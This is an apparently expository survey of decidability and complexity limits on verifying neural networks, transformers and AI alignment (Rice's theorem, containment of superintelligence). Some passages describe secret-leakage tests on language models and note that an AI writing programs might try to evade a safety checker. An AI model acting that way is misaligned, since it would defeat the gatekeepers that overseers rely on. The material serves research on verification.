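A classifier can label every training and test point correctly and still change its answer after a tiny change in the input. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) builds on a theorem by Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić. For a large family of data distributions, that theorem gives a network that performs very well on the data but is unstable on some of that data. A stable network also exists, but it may need a different architecture. The newer paper proves that the stable network can have the same architecture and almost the same weights as the unstable one.

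The unstable network in the proof has two hidden units for each of its n inputs and a threshold at the end. It outputs 1 if every coordinate lies between −1/√n and 1/√n, and 0 otherwise, so the points labelled 1 form a cube. If the data in class 1 lie at the cube's corners and all other data lie some distance outside, the network classifies all the data correctly. But a small random shift keeps a corner point inside the cube only if every coordinate moves inwards. This has probability 2^-n, so with 10 inputs, 99.9% of small shifts change the corner point's label.

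A slightly larger cube also classifies all the data correctly, and small shifts no longer change any labels. Both networks have zero loss, so minimising the loss doesn't favour the stable one. Penalising large weights doesn't help either, because we can multiply all the weights and biases in the hidden layer by the same small positive number without changing either classifier, and the two networks' weights then become almost identical.

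Instability can affect nearly half of the data. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − e^-50, at least 4,500 points in a sample of 10,000 are unstable. The theorem applies to ReLU and similar activations but not to sigmoids.

The theorem shows that an unstable network can minimise the loss, but not that ordinary training will find it. It also does not rule out an algorithm that computes a stable network. If the data and weights are rational, a complete verifier can check local robustness at every data point and so distinguish the two cubes. An algorithm that goes through the rational networks and verifies each one will eventually find a stable network. Bastounis and colleagues suggest adversarial training, which adds shifted copies of the data, but warn that checking every shift may be overwhelming when n is large. A complete verifier covers all shifts at once, though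 it may take exponential time.

Robustness at the available data points is also weak evidence of robustness on future inputs. Bastounis and colleagues construct distributions in which unstable points are too rare to appear in most samples. In the simplest case, for a network with n inputs, a new point is unstable with probability 2^-(n+1), or about one in 2.1 million when n is 20. A sample of 100,000 points then contains no unstable points with probability 95%, so a verifier would usually certify every point in the sample. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the sample must be exponentially large in n to reduce this risk. But the missed failures are correspondingly rare, so they matter mainly if the system processes very many inputs or an attacker can choose its inputs.

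### Reconstructing a signal from incomplete measurements

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner often takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels. If x is the image, written as a list of N numbers, the scanner returns m < N measurements y = Ax + e, where the matrix A describes the scanner and e is noise. Many images fit the same measurements. A common method, basis pursuit, chooses one that fits and has the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours images with many zeros:

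minimise |x₁| + … + |x_N| subject to ‖Ax − y‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. A related method, the lasso, minimises λ(|x₁| + … + |x_N|) + ‖Ax − y‖² without a constraint. Engineers also train neural networks to produce x from y.

In *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware*, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022) prove that, for ε between 0 and ¼, no Turing machine working from approximations of A and y can solve basis pursuit with an error below ¼ for every A and y. This holds even if A and y have limited size and the machine may choose any solution when there are several. For a version of the lasso in which ‖Ax − y‖ is not squared, the corresponding error bound is ⅛, for rational λ between 0 and 5/4.

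Such proofs use pairs of inputs that come arbitrarily close together while their solutions stay apart. One measurement and two unknowns are enough to show how this works. Let y = 1, ε = 0.1 and A = (a₁, a₂), so that a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ must be at least 0.9. The cheapest solution uses only the unknown with the larger coefficient:

| a₁ | a₂ | Best x₁ | Best x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 1 | 0.899 | 0 |
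| 1 | 1.001 | 0 | 0.899 |
| 1 | 1 | Any number from 0 to 0.9 | 0.9 − x₁ |

Suppose a₁ = a₂ = 1. An algorithm can read only finitely many approximations of these numbers before it answers. Those approximations also fit a pair in which a₁ is slightly larger than a₂, and another in which a₂ is slightly larger than a₁. The solutions for those two pairs are about 1.27 apart, so the algorithm's answer is at least 0.63 away from one of them.

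The barrier applies only to a single algorithm that must handle every A. If A = (1, 1) is known in advance, the algorithm can always use the first unknown, and a small ReLU network then gives an exact solution for every y:

x₁ = ReLU(y − ε) − ReLU(−y − ε), x₂ = 0.

A similar network exists for every A in which a₁ and a₂ are not both zero. To find this network, an algorithm would have to determine which coefficient is larger in absolute value, and it cannot do this from approximations. No single ReLU network that takes both A and y as inputs can achieve the required accuracy, whatever hardware computes its weights, because its output changes continuously with A.

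The error here is the distance to an optimal solution, and a point far from one may still have nearly the optimal objective value. In the first row, x = (0, 0.9) satisfies the constraint, and its sum is less than 0.001 above the optimum. But if x₁ and x₂ are pixels, this point and the optimal solution are different pictures that the measurement barely distinguishes, so even an exact solution to the optimisation problem may be the wrong image.

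Algorithms can fail even when every input is well conditioned, meaning roughly that small errors don't have large effects on the solution. Boche and colleagues report earlier work that gives, for every k above 2, a class of well-conditioned inputs on which no algorithm can always achieve an error of 10^-k. No algorithm can therefore train a network to that accuracy on the whole class.

### Exact inputs and BSS machines

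*Inverse Problems are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware*, by the same authors (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2022), reaches the opposite conclusion for BSS machines. Squaring turns the constraint ‖Ax − y‖ ≤ ε into a polynomial inequality. Writing each unknown as w − z, with w and z non-negative, and minimising the sum of all the w and z removes the absolute values. The task is then to minimise a polynomial over a set defined by polynomial inequalities. Tarski's method does this with exact arithmetic and comparisons for every A and y of a given size, even if ε is part of the input.

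MRI data are complex numbers, and computing their absolute values requires square roots, which a BSS machine cannot compute exactly. Boche and colleagues therefore replace each absolute value with the sum of the absolute values of the number's real and imaginary parts, which slightly changes the problem.

However, square roots can also appear in the solution of the real problem. Suppose that the two measurements are a·x₁ and x₂, for some a > 0, that a third unknown affects neither, and that y₁ and y₂ are larger than ε. The only solution has

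x₂ = y₂ − εa/√(1 + a²).

No quotient of polynomials in a equals this expression on any interval, so no BSS machine can compute it exactly for every a. The published theorem on basis pursuit is therefore correct only for a single measurement. With more measurements, a BSS machine can still approximate a solution to any accuracy by using Tarski's method to find smaller and smaller boxes that contain it.

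The theorem for the lasso is correct as it stands. Once an algorithm has fixed which unknowns are positive, negative or zero, the conditions for an optimal solution are linear, so a BSS machine can solve them exactly. The solution also jumps when the larger coefficient switches between a₁ and a₂. The lasso therefore shows the difference between the two models most clearly, since a BSS machine can find an exact solution, while a Turing machine given approximations of A and y cannot even approximate one.

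But a Turing machine can run the same procedures if the entries of A and y are exact rational or algebraic numbers, as the entries of the discrete Fourier matrix in MRI are. Boche and colleagues write that Turing machines cannot eliminate quantifiers in general, but this is true only if the coefficients are given as approximations. A digital computer can therefore solve the problem for the A and y stored in its memory, using exact fractions or enough digits. If both the input and the output must fit a fixed format, a program can compare every x the format allows.

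The difference therefore comes from exact inputs, not from analog computation. Boche and colleagues report that BSS machines given only approximations of A and y fail in the same way as Turing machines.

### Could analog hardware supply the guarantees?

Boche and colleagues nevertheless suggest that analog hardware may one day make reliable reconstruction possible where digital hardware cannot. Their main candidates are neuromorphic chips, which imitate biological neurons and represent some numbers by voltages or currents. IBM, Intel and Samsung have worked on such chips. The researchers acknowledge that analog computing has no general mathematical model, and that the BSS model is unsuitable for judging current analog hardware.

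In the example with two unknowns, the device would have to determine which coefficient is larger, however small the difference. If a circuit represents the coefficients by voltages near 1 volt with a random error of about 1 millivolt, it cannot reliably distinguish 1 from 1.0001. The 64-bit floating-point format can distinguish 1 from a number about 2 × 10^-16 larger. Averaging n independent readings reduces the error only by a factor of √n, so the circuit would need about 10^25 readings to match this precision. Even if it kept averaging more readings, the circuit would produce only better approximations, which are not enough to solve the problem.

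A perfect BSS machine would face the same difficulty with a real scanner. The scanner's operators know A only through a model and calibration, and the measurements y contain noise, so the machine would receive approximations of both. Boche and colleagues object that a model with inexact inputs ignores the BSS machine's main strength, processing real numbers without error. The objection is fair when comparing abstract machines, but a guarantee for a scanner has to cover the measurements it actually makes. Neuromorphic chips may still be worth building because they could use much less energy.

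## Recurrent networks, control loops and transformers

The networks discussed so far take an input of fixed size and process it in a fixed number of steps. A controller that steers a vehicle runs for as long as the vehicle moves, and a language model accepts texts of many lengths. Without a limit on the number of steps or the length of the text, no algorithm can decide every safety property, even when all the weights are rational. Limiting the steps, the length or the bits in each number makes these properties decidable, but deciding them often takes more time or memory than any computer could provide.

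### A control loop that can run any program

In a control loop, a network N receives the state x of a physical system, called the plant, and returns a control signal. The plant moves to a new state P(x, N(x)), and the cycle repeats. The loop is safe if it never reaches a bad state from any allowed starting state. Schilling and Zimmermann prove in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that no algorithm can decide whether such a loop reaches a given set of states. This holds even for the trivial plant whose new state is the control signal itself. The loop then applies the network repeatedly to its own output, like a recurrent network that receives no further input.

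The proof uses two-counter machines, which are programs with numbered lines and two counters that each hold a non-negative whole number. A line can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from a counter that isn't 0, jump to another line if a counter is 0, or stop. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that these programs can simulate every Turing machine, because one whole number can store several others as exponents. For example, 2^a·3^b stores a and b. So no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary two-counter machine stops.

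The following program counts c down to 0. Its second counter, d, stays at 0, so line 2 always jumps.

| Line | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 0 | If c = 0, go to line 3 |
| 1 | Subtract 1 from c |
| 2 | If d = 0, go to line 0 |
| 3 | Stop |

The state of the loop consists of the current line number p and the counters c and d. For each line ℓ except the last, the network computes an indicator

a_ℓ = ReLU(ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − ℓ)),

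which is 1 if p = ℓ and 0 if p is any other whole number. The inner expression is the example network from the first section, shifted so that its peak is at ℓ. One pass through the network then produces the next state:

new c = ReLU(c − a₁)

new d = d

new p = p + a₀ + a₁ + a₂ + 2·ReLU(a₀ − c) − 3·ReLU(a₂ − d)

The three indicators in the last formula advance p by one line. The term ReLU(a₀ − c) is 1 only if the program is at line 0 and c is 0. It then adds 2 more, so p becomes 3. The last term takes the program from line 2 back to line 0. At line 3 every indicator is 0 and the state no longer changes. If c starts at 2, the pairs (p, c) are (0, 2), (1, 2), (2, 1), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 0), (0, 0) and (3, 0), so the loop reaches line 3 after seven passes.

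Any other two-counter program translates in the same way, so an algorithm that could decide whether p ever reaches the number of the last line would solve the halting problem. The networks in Schilling and Zimmermann's proof have whole-number weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and each loop has a single starting state. Schilling and Zimmermann also show that one hidden layer is enough. They place the layers side by side in one wide layer, so that seven passes compute what one pass did before, and add a signal that marks every seventh pass, the only one whose output counts.

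### How to confirm that a loop is safe

Failure is semi-decidable for a single starting state, since an algorithm can run the loop until it fails. The algorithm can also handle infinitely many starting states if linear inequalities describe them. A ReLU network turns a region with flat sides into finitely many such regions, so the algorithm can compute every state the loop can reach after any given number of steps. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for all plants that Büchi automata can describe, including plants that switch between several linear rules, as in models of adaptive cruise control.

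Safety is not semi-decidable in general, because failure is semi-decidable and the problem would be decidable if both were. But many safe loops have a simple proof using an invariant, which is a set of states that contains every starting state and no bad state, and that the loop cannot leave. Suppose line 1 of the example adds 1 to c instead of subtracting it, and c starts at 1. The states with d = 0, c ≥ 1 and p equal to 0, 1 or 2 form an invariant, so the loop never reaches line 3. A verifier can confirm this by checking one pass from each of the three values of p.

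However, some safe loops have no invariant definable by finitely many linear inequalities with rational coefficients. If every safe loop had such an invariant, an algorithm could test candidates one by one until it found one, and safety would be semi-decidable.

If the safety claim covers only the first k steps and the plant follows linear rules, a verifier can combine k copies of the network and the plant into one feedforward network and apply the methods for ReLU networks. Finite-width arithmetic removes the need for a step limit. For example, a loop that stores its state in three 64-bit numbers has at most 2^192 states, so it must eventually repeat one. This applies only to a simulated plant, because a real vehicle's position isn't rounded to 64 bits. A Turing machine that receives only approximations of the weights cannot decide reachability either, because the numbers it must handle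 include exact whole numbers.

### Networks of width four and the time bound

The counters in this construction can become arbitrarily large. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, keep every number between 0 and 1 and use no layer with more than four units, yet their loops can still simulate any Turing machine. They store the machine's tape in the base-4 digits of a number, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. The tape 0, 1, 1 becomes

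x = 1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 = 31/64.

If the first symbol is 0, x lies between ¼ and ½, and if it is 1, x lies between ¾ and 1. The formula ReLU(4x − 2) − ReLU(4x − 3) therefore equals the first symbol. To remove that symbol, the network multiplies x by 4 and subtracts the first base-4 digit. For x = 31/64, which encodes 0, 1, 1, this gives 4·31/64 − 1 = 15/16, the encoding of 1, 1. Binary digits would not work, because the first binary digit jumps at ½ and a ReLU network is continuous.

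The starting states in a verification query usually fill a box, and most points of the box encode no tape. At x = 0.6, for example, the formula reads the meaningless symbol 0.4, and the simulation may then reach the bad state even if the machine never would. The network cannot first convert every point of the box into a valid encoding, because there are gaps between the valid encodings and a continuous conversion would have to send the whole box to a single point. Bournez and colleagues instead reserve the fourth number as a flag, which becomes positive when the simulation reads an invalid digit and never returns to 0. The query is then whether the loop can reach the bad state while the flag is still 0.

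The complexity of this query depends on how the instance specifies the maximum number of steps:

| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity of deciding whether the loop reaches its target |
|---|---|
| In unary, with one symbol per step | NP-complete |
| In binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| No limit | Undecidable |

A limit of a million steps takes a million symbols in unary but only 20 digits in binary. A short instance with a binary limit can therefore cover an exponentially long run. NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP that allows exponentially long proofs and exponential time to check them. Its complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas this is only believed of NP-complete problems.

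Bournez and colleagues conclude that the computation needed for verification grows with the number of steps rather than with the width of the network. Verification takes polynomial time at width 1, and the case of width 2 is open. They also prove that verification is NP-complete for networks with activations such as sigmoid and tanh and two more units per layer, if the limit is given in unary and the query allows a tolerance.

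The simulation needs exact arithmetic, because every shift of the tape multiplies earlier errors by 4. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, so it can hold only about 26 base-4 digits of tape. Bournez and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that loops which never increase the distance between two states are easier to verify, because they cannot magnify later digits as the tape shifts do.

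### Real constants as stored answers

With rational constants, a BSS machine can do no more on rational inputs than a Turing machine, so reachability remains undecidable.

Formally, reachability for the loops with rational weights becomes decidable if the BSS machine may contain an arbitrary real constant, such as the one in the first section whose digits answer the halting problem. These loops, together with their starting sets and targets, have finite descriptions, so they can be numbered like programs. A constant r can then store in its n-th binary digit whether the n-th loop reaches its target. The machine reads that digit by repeatedly doubling r and subtracting 1 whenever the result is at least 1.

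We learn nothing about loops from this decidability result, because the argument uses only the fact that each loop has a finite description. By the same argument, the open questions about sigmoid networks with rational weights are decidable in the same sense. No program can approximate r to arbitrary accuracy. Its first million digits would give the answers for the first million loops, but an ordinary table could store the same answers.

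A network's input can store answers too. *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks*, by the same three researchers, constructs a single ReLU network that can approximate any continuous function on a unit cube to any accuracy. The user encodes the function in the digits of one input, then applies the network to its own output enough times to reach the desired accuracy. This works even for functions that no algorithm can compute, because the digits already contain the information needed to approximate them.

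Stored answers no longer help if the starting state can be any real number. Consider the network

g(x) = 3x − 6·ReLU(x − ½),

and ask whether repeated application ever produces a value of −1 or less. A starting point strictly between ⅓ and ⅔ goes above 1, then below 0, and then triples at every step, so it reaches the target. The starting points that never do form the Cantor set. This is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after one removes its open middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. It has uncountably many points but contains no interval.

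As the first section explained, a BSS machine has countably many finite paths, and the inputs that follow each path form finitely many intervals and isolated points. The inputs for which the machine answers "never" would have to form exactly the Cantor set. That set contains no interval, so each path that answers "never" could cover only finitely many points, and all such paths together only countably many. The Cantor set is uncountable, so no BSS machine can decide this question for every real starting point, whatever constants it contains.

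For this loop, a Turing machine can decide the question for every rational starting point. If x is a multiple of 1/q, so are all later values, and the loop must either leave the interval or repeat a value. From 0.1 it goes to 0.3 and then alternates between 0.9 and 0.3. A Turing machine that can only approximate the starting point can confirm that the loop reaches the target, but from 0.1 it can never rule this out, because starting points arbitrarily close to 0.1 do reach it. A 64-bit program always returns an answer, but its answer for 0.1 is wrong because it stores a slightly different number and every step triples the error. After about 30 steps the values drift out of the cycle, and they eventually fall below −1.

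### Transformers that read text of any length

The transformer is the architecture behind current language models. It represents a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a vector to each. Its attention layers update each vector with a weighted average over the other positions. The weights depend on a score for each pair of positions. The usual method, softmax, gives a position with score s a weight proportional to e^s. Theorists often study hardmax instead, which divides the weight equally among the positions with the highest score.

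*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a given encoder, which reads a whole text and then accepts or rejects it, accepts any text at all. Many searches for a violation reduce to this question. For example, if an encoder should accept only texts in which every key is followed by a value, a violation is an accepted text that breaks this rule.

The question is undecidable for hardmax encoders. The proof uses a tiling puzzle in which the player fills rows of one, two, three and more squares with tiles from a finite set. Neighbouring tiles must match, and the first and last tiles are given. No algorithm can decide, for every such puzzle, whether it has a solution, because successive rows can record successive steps of a Turing machine.

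The encoder receives a proposed solution as a text, row by row. Each token carries its position number and the sum of all position numbers so far, from which two layers compute the tile's row and column. With rows counted from 0, the neighbour of a tile in row i in the next row is i + 1 positions later. Three attention heads find this neighbour, the previous tile and the next tile, and ReLU units check that the tiles match. The encoder accepts a text only if it is a correct solution, so it accepts some text exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

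This proof needs little precision. Every number in the computation is at most polynomial in the length n of the text, so the number of bits needed to store it grows only like log n. For a text of a million tokens, the sum of all the position numbers takes 39 bits. Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem remains undecidable when precision grows this slowly.

They then identify two restrictions that make it decidable. The first is a limit on the length of the text, which leaves finitely many texts to check. The problem is then NP-complete if the limit is written in unary and NEXPTIME-complete if it is written in binary, the same rise in complexity as for iterated networks. Checking every text is infeasible even when the texts are short, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 texts of 1,000 tokens.

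The second restriction is fixed-width arithmetic, which makes the problem decidable for texts of any length. An encoder with a fixed number of bits can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so one can cut passages out of a very long accepted text and the encoder will still accept it. If the position signals are periodic and the encoder accepts any text, it accepts one at most exponentially long in the size of the encoder, so the problem is in NEXPTIME. Sälzer and colleagues prove that with arbitrary position signals the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME.

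### Softmax attention and polynomial equations

That paper left the question open for softmax. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) proves that it is undecidable for softmax too, even for encoders with only two attention layers and no information about the order of the tokens.

The proof turns polynomial equations into encoders. If all scores are equal, softmax gives every position the same weight and attention takes an average, which lets the encoder count. For the equation x² = 2y² + 1, a text with x letters "a" and y letters "b" stands for a candidate solution. The encoder adds an end marker, so "aaabb", which stands for x = 3 and y = 2, has six positions. The first attention layer computes the proportions of "a", "b" and the end marker, which are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6.

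The second layer multiplies proportions. To square 3/6, every position that holds an "a" keeps the value 3/6 and every other position replaces it with 0. The average over all six positions is then (3/6)·(3/6) = 9/36. The encoder computes 4/36 and 1/36 in the same way, and from these the output

(1 − |x² − 2y² − 1|)/(x + y + 1)².

For "aaabb" the output is 1/36. Because x and y are whole numbers, the output is positive exactly when the equation holds. The encoder therefore accepts some text exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial equation. Two layers are enough for any polynomial equation, because one can rewrite it as a system of quadratic equations.

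Each text needs only finitely many bits, but no fixed number of bits is enough for all texts. In the standard 16-bit floating-point format, for example, the smallest positive number is 2^-24, so the output for a correct solution rounds to 0 and the construction fails once the text is longer than about 5,800 tokens. *The Counting Power of Transformers* notes that precision growing like log n is enough, as in the tiling proof.

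### Attention to a single position

In a unique-hard-attention transformer, each attention head copies the vector from the single position with the highest score. If several positions tie, it takes the leftmost or the rightmost. Because the heads never average, the numbers the transformer computes don't need more bits as the text gets longer. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that an algorithm can decide whether such a transformer accepts at least one text, for any rational weights and with no limit on the text's length.

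The problem is nevertheless EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Bergsträßer and colleagues again encode tilings, but with rows of 2^N tiles. Each tile in the text carries its column number as a label of N binary digits. An attention head can then find a tile's neighbour in the previous row, because it is the most recent earlier tile with the same label. A small transformer can therefore check the steps of a machine with an exponentially long tape.

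For every n, Bergsträßer and colleagues construct a transformer of size polynomial in n whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 10, that is about 10^308. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete. The hardness results hold even for fixed-precision whole numbers.

| Result | Attention | Numbers | Length of text | Does the transformer accept any text? |
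|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sälzer and colleagues | Hardmax | Exact, or with bits growing like log n | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Sälzer and colleagues | Hardmax | Exact | Limited | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete, depending on how the limit is written |
| Sälzer and colleagues | Softmax or hardmax | Fixed width | Unlimited | Decidable; NEXPTIME-hard with arbitrary position signals |
| *The Counting Power of Transformers* | Softmax | Exact, or with bits growing like log n | Unlimited | Undecidable |
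| Bergsträßer and colleagues | One position per head | Exact rational or fixed width | Unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |

The undecidable cases remain undecidable for a Turing machine that can only approximate the weights and for a BSS machine with rational constants. A BSS machine could again look up the answers in a suitable real constant.

### Language models with a finite context window

A deployed language model has fixed weights, fixed numerical precision and a bounded context window. Many proofs that transformers can simulate any Turing machine let the window or the precision grow with the input, as Cui, Wei and He (2026) point out in *Position*. Such proofs describe a family of ever larger models rather than a single deployed one. The undecidability theorems for encoders also need precision that grows with the text, so they don't apply to a deployed model.

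Language models generate text in a loop, adding one token at a time. If the prompt and output must fit in the model's context window, there are finitely many prompts, and an algorithm can in principle try them all. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) studies the property that no prompt up to a given length makes a model reveal protected text. If the model always produces the same output for the same prompt, certifying this property is co-NP-complete. If the model chooses tokens at random and the property limits the probability of a leak, the verifier may also have to count random outcomes, which makes the problem harder under standard assumptions.

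Some restrictions on attention make certification fast. Feng and Stiller give a polynomial-time algorithm for models with two output tokens in which only the last layer has a head that attends to the whole text. Every earlier layer must be local, so that each position depends on a number of neighbours at most logarithmic in the text's length. With two layers that attend to the whole text, the problem is already co-NP-complete.

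They also planted secrets in language models and, for each combination of secret and model, tried all 4,096 prompts in a set. In 30 combinations, at least one prompt revealed the secret. Testing 256 of the prompts at random would be expected to miss every leak in 41% of these combinations. Trying every prompt finds such leaks, but each additional yes-or-no choice in a prompt doubles the number of prompts to try.

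Prompts longer than the context window require a rule for which tokens the model sees at each step. Many coding assistants summarise older text when the window is full. Cui and colleagues show that such a system has constant memory. It therefore has finitely many states, so an algorithm can decide whether any prompt, however long, leads to a forbidden output.

Another rule slides the window along the text and adds each new token at the far end, so that the whole text serves as memory. Cui and colleagues show that the system's memory is then proportional to the length of the prompt. An algorithm can still decide what the system does on any given prompt, because the system must eventually stop or repeat a state. But no algorithm can decide, for all such systems, whether some prompt leads to a forbidden output. With this much memory, a system can check whether its prompt is a complete record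 of a given program running until it halts, and produce the forbidden output only if it is. Such a prompt exists exactly when the program halts, so deciding whether one exists would solve the halting problem.

The size of the window also determines what a transformer with a fixed number of bits can compute. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) proves that hardmax transformers whose window grows with the input can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to the window. The position signals in these transformers change as the window grows. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if these signals are fixed too, a single finite-precision transformer cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length.

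*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that softmax transformers that write out intermediate steps can simulate counter machines like the one above. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the only known result of this kind uses a transformer that takes exponentially more steps than the machine it simulates and needs precision that grows in proportion to the machine's running time.

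An agent is a language model that can use tools and external memory. Qiao and colleagues prove that finite-precision transformers can simulate any Turing machine, given unlimited memory and a few simple tools. Cui and colleagues observe that if one of the tools runs Python programs, the system has this power whatever the transformer does. Real storage is finite, so the agent's behaviour is decidable in principle, but one gigabyte of memory has 2^(8 billion) possible states. A verifier that cannot search so many states has to treat the agent as an arbitrary program, and general limits such as Rice's theorem then apply.

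## Alignment as a property of arbitrary programs

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes is aligned, unless the definition of alignment counts every program as aligned or none. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem rules out a single procedure for all programs but not a proof about a particular one, so it does not support the conclusion in several papers that nobody can certify an AI system as aligned. Separately, most of what people mean by alignment has no formal definition, so there is nothing precise to prove.

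### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns properties of the function a program computes, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of this kind for all programs. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as having at most 100 lines, which can be easy to check.

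No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever print a certain forbidden word. Given any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P without showing its output, and prints the forbidden word if P halts. Q prints the word if and only if P halts, so an algorithm that could decide this for every program would solve the halting problem. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives this construction in two lines of code.

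For any other property, Q runs P and then behaves like some program R chosen in advance. If P never halts, Q computes the same function as a program that runs forever. If a program that runs forever has the property, we choose an R that lacks it; otherwise, we choose an R that has it. In both cases, we can tell whether P halts from whether Q has the property.

### From programs to alignment

Melo, Máximo and colleagues apply the theorem to AI models in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), revised as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They assume that a model may be any program, and that human values are given by a computable judge function, which takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. The judge must reject at least one output and accept at least one for every input.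 A model is aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input.

Melo and colleagues also adapt the self-reference argument for the halting problem. A model that runs a supposed verifier on its own code can do the opposite of what the verifier predicts.

This definition leaves open whether a model that never answers counts as aligned. Rice's theorem applies in either case, but the choice affects what a verifier can confirm. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares three rules that a gatekeeper might apply to programs written by an AI assistant:

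| Rule | Can an algorithm confirm every violation? | Can an algorithm confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report for either value of a secret | No | No |
| Eventually give a valid answer to every input | No | No |
| Any of these, judged on the first T steps only | Yes | Yes |

Running a program long enough reveals any forbidden operation it performs. Different entries at the same place in the two reports confirm that a secret has leaked. But if one report has three entries and the other has four, the missing entry may still come, no matter how long we have waited. Waiting also can't distinguish an answer that will never come from one that is slow.

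Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, had used the same reduction to argue that nobody can ensure that a superintelligent system is harmless. According to CSER, their argument also assumes that such a system might run arbitrary programs as subroutines, in ways nobody can predict. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, go further, arguing from the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems that misalignment is inevitable in systems general enough to be universal computers. But undecidability does not make any particular system misaligned. A program that prints one approved sentence and stops is aligned, even though no algorithm can recognise all such programs.

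### Proofs about one program

CSER objects that engineers want to verify particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Sorting is a closer comparison, because computer scientists have proved that standard sorting programs work on lists of any length, even though no algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts correctly. So a program's having infinitely many possible inputs, or being written in a general-purpose language, doesn't prevent it from being certified.

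Rice's theorem also doesn't guarantee that every safe program can be proved safe. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. Proving this program safe would prove Goldbach's conjecture, which is still open. Some safe programs cannot be proved safe in a given system of axioms. For example, a program might search for a contradiction in the axioms and misbehave if it finds one. The program is safe if the axioms are consistent, but Gödel showed that consistent axioms that include basic arithmetic cannot prove their own consistency.

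Any fixed set of rules has gaps of this kind. In Pérez-Acle's terms, a rulebook is a finite set of rules for checking evidence that a program is safe. A program can search for evidence of its own safety that the rulebook accepts, and perform the forbidden operation if it finds any. If the rulebook is sound, the search never succeeds, so the program is safe but the rulebook accepts no evidence that it is. The program need only be slightly longer than the rulebook. Anyone who trusts the rulebook can add this program to it, but the longer rulebook will miss another safe program.

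Such programs are built to defeat the checker. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. But random programs are a poor guide to the programs an AI model writes, especially if the model is trying to get past the checker.

A gatekeeper also doesn't have to classify every program correctly. Pérez-Acle points out that it needs only a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. If the only programs it must admit are those that come with a valid proof, checking the proof is enough.

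### Designs that always stop

Melo and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own theorem. They propose that developers start from a finite set of models and operations with proven properties, and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. This gives infinitely many systems that are aligned by construction, although most programs are not among them.

Their first example is a feedforward network, which always halts because it performs a fixed number of operations. The class of such networks therefore does not include all programs, and Rice's theorem does not apply to it. If the input has a fixed number of bits, a verifier can in principle run the network and the judge on every input.

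Melo and colleagues also write that making halting decidable makes alignment decidable. This is true only if the inputs are limited too. For any program P, we can build a second program that, on input n, runs P for n steps and prints the forbidden word if P has stopped by then. The second program halts on every input, but it is safe exactly when P never halts, which no algorithm can decide for every P. A fixed limit on the total number of steps makes alignment decidable, because a program can then read only a limited part of its input, leaving finitely many cases to check.

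A simpler design filters the model's outputs instead of verifying the model. The filter runs the judge on each output and replaces any rejected output with one that the judge accepts. The combined system is aligned whatever the model does, provided that the model always halts. However, the filter requires extra computation and produces some useless answers, and the guarantee is only as reliable as the judge.

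Agents can lose these guarantees because they call a model in a loop. Melo and colleagues suggest a global step counter, or a utility function with a time penalty that grows until stopping is always the better choice. The counter forces the system to stop, but the penalty only makes stopping preferable, so proving that the system halts also requires proving that it maximises the utility function.

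### Testing inputs and reading weights

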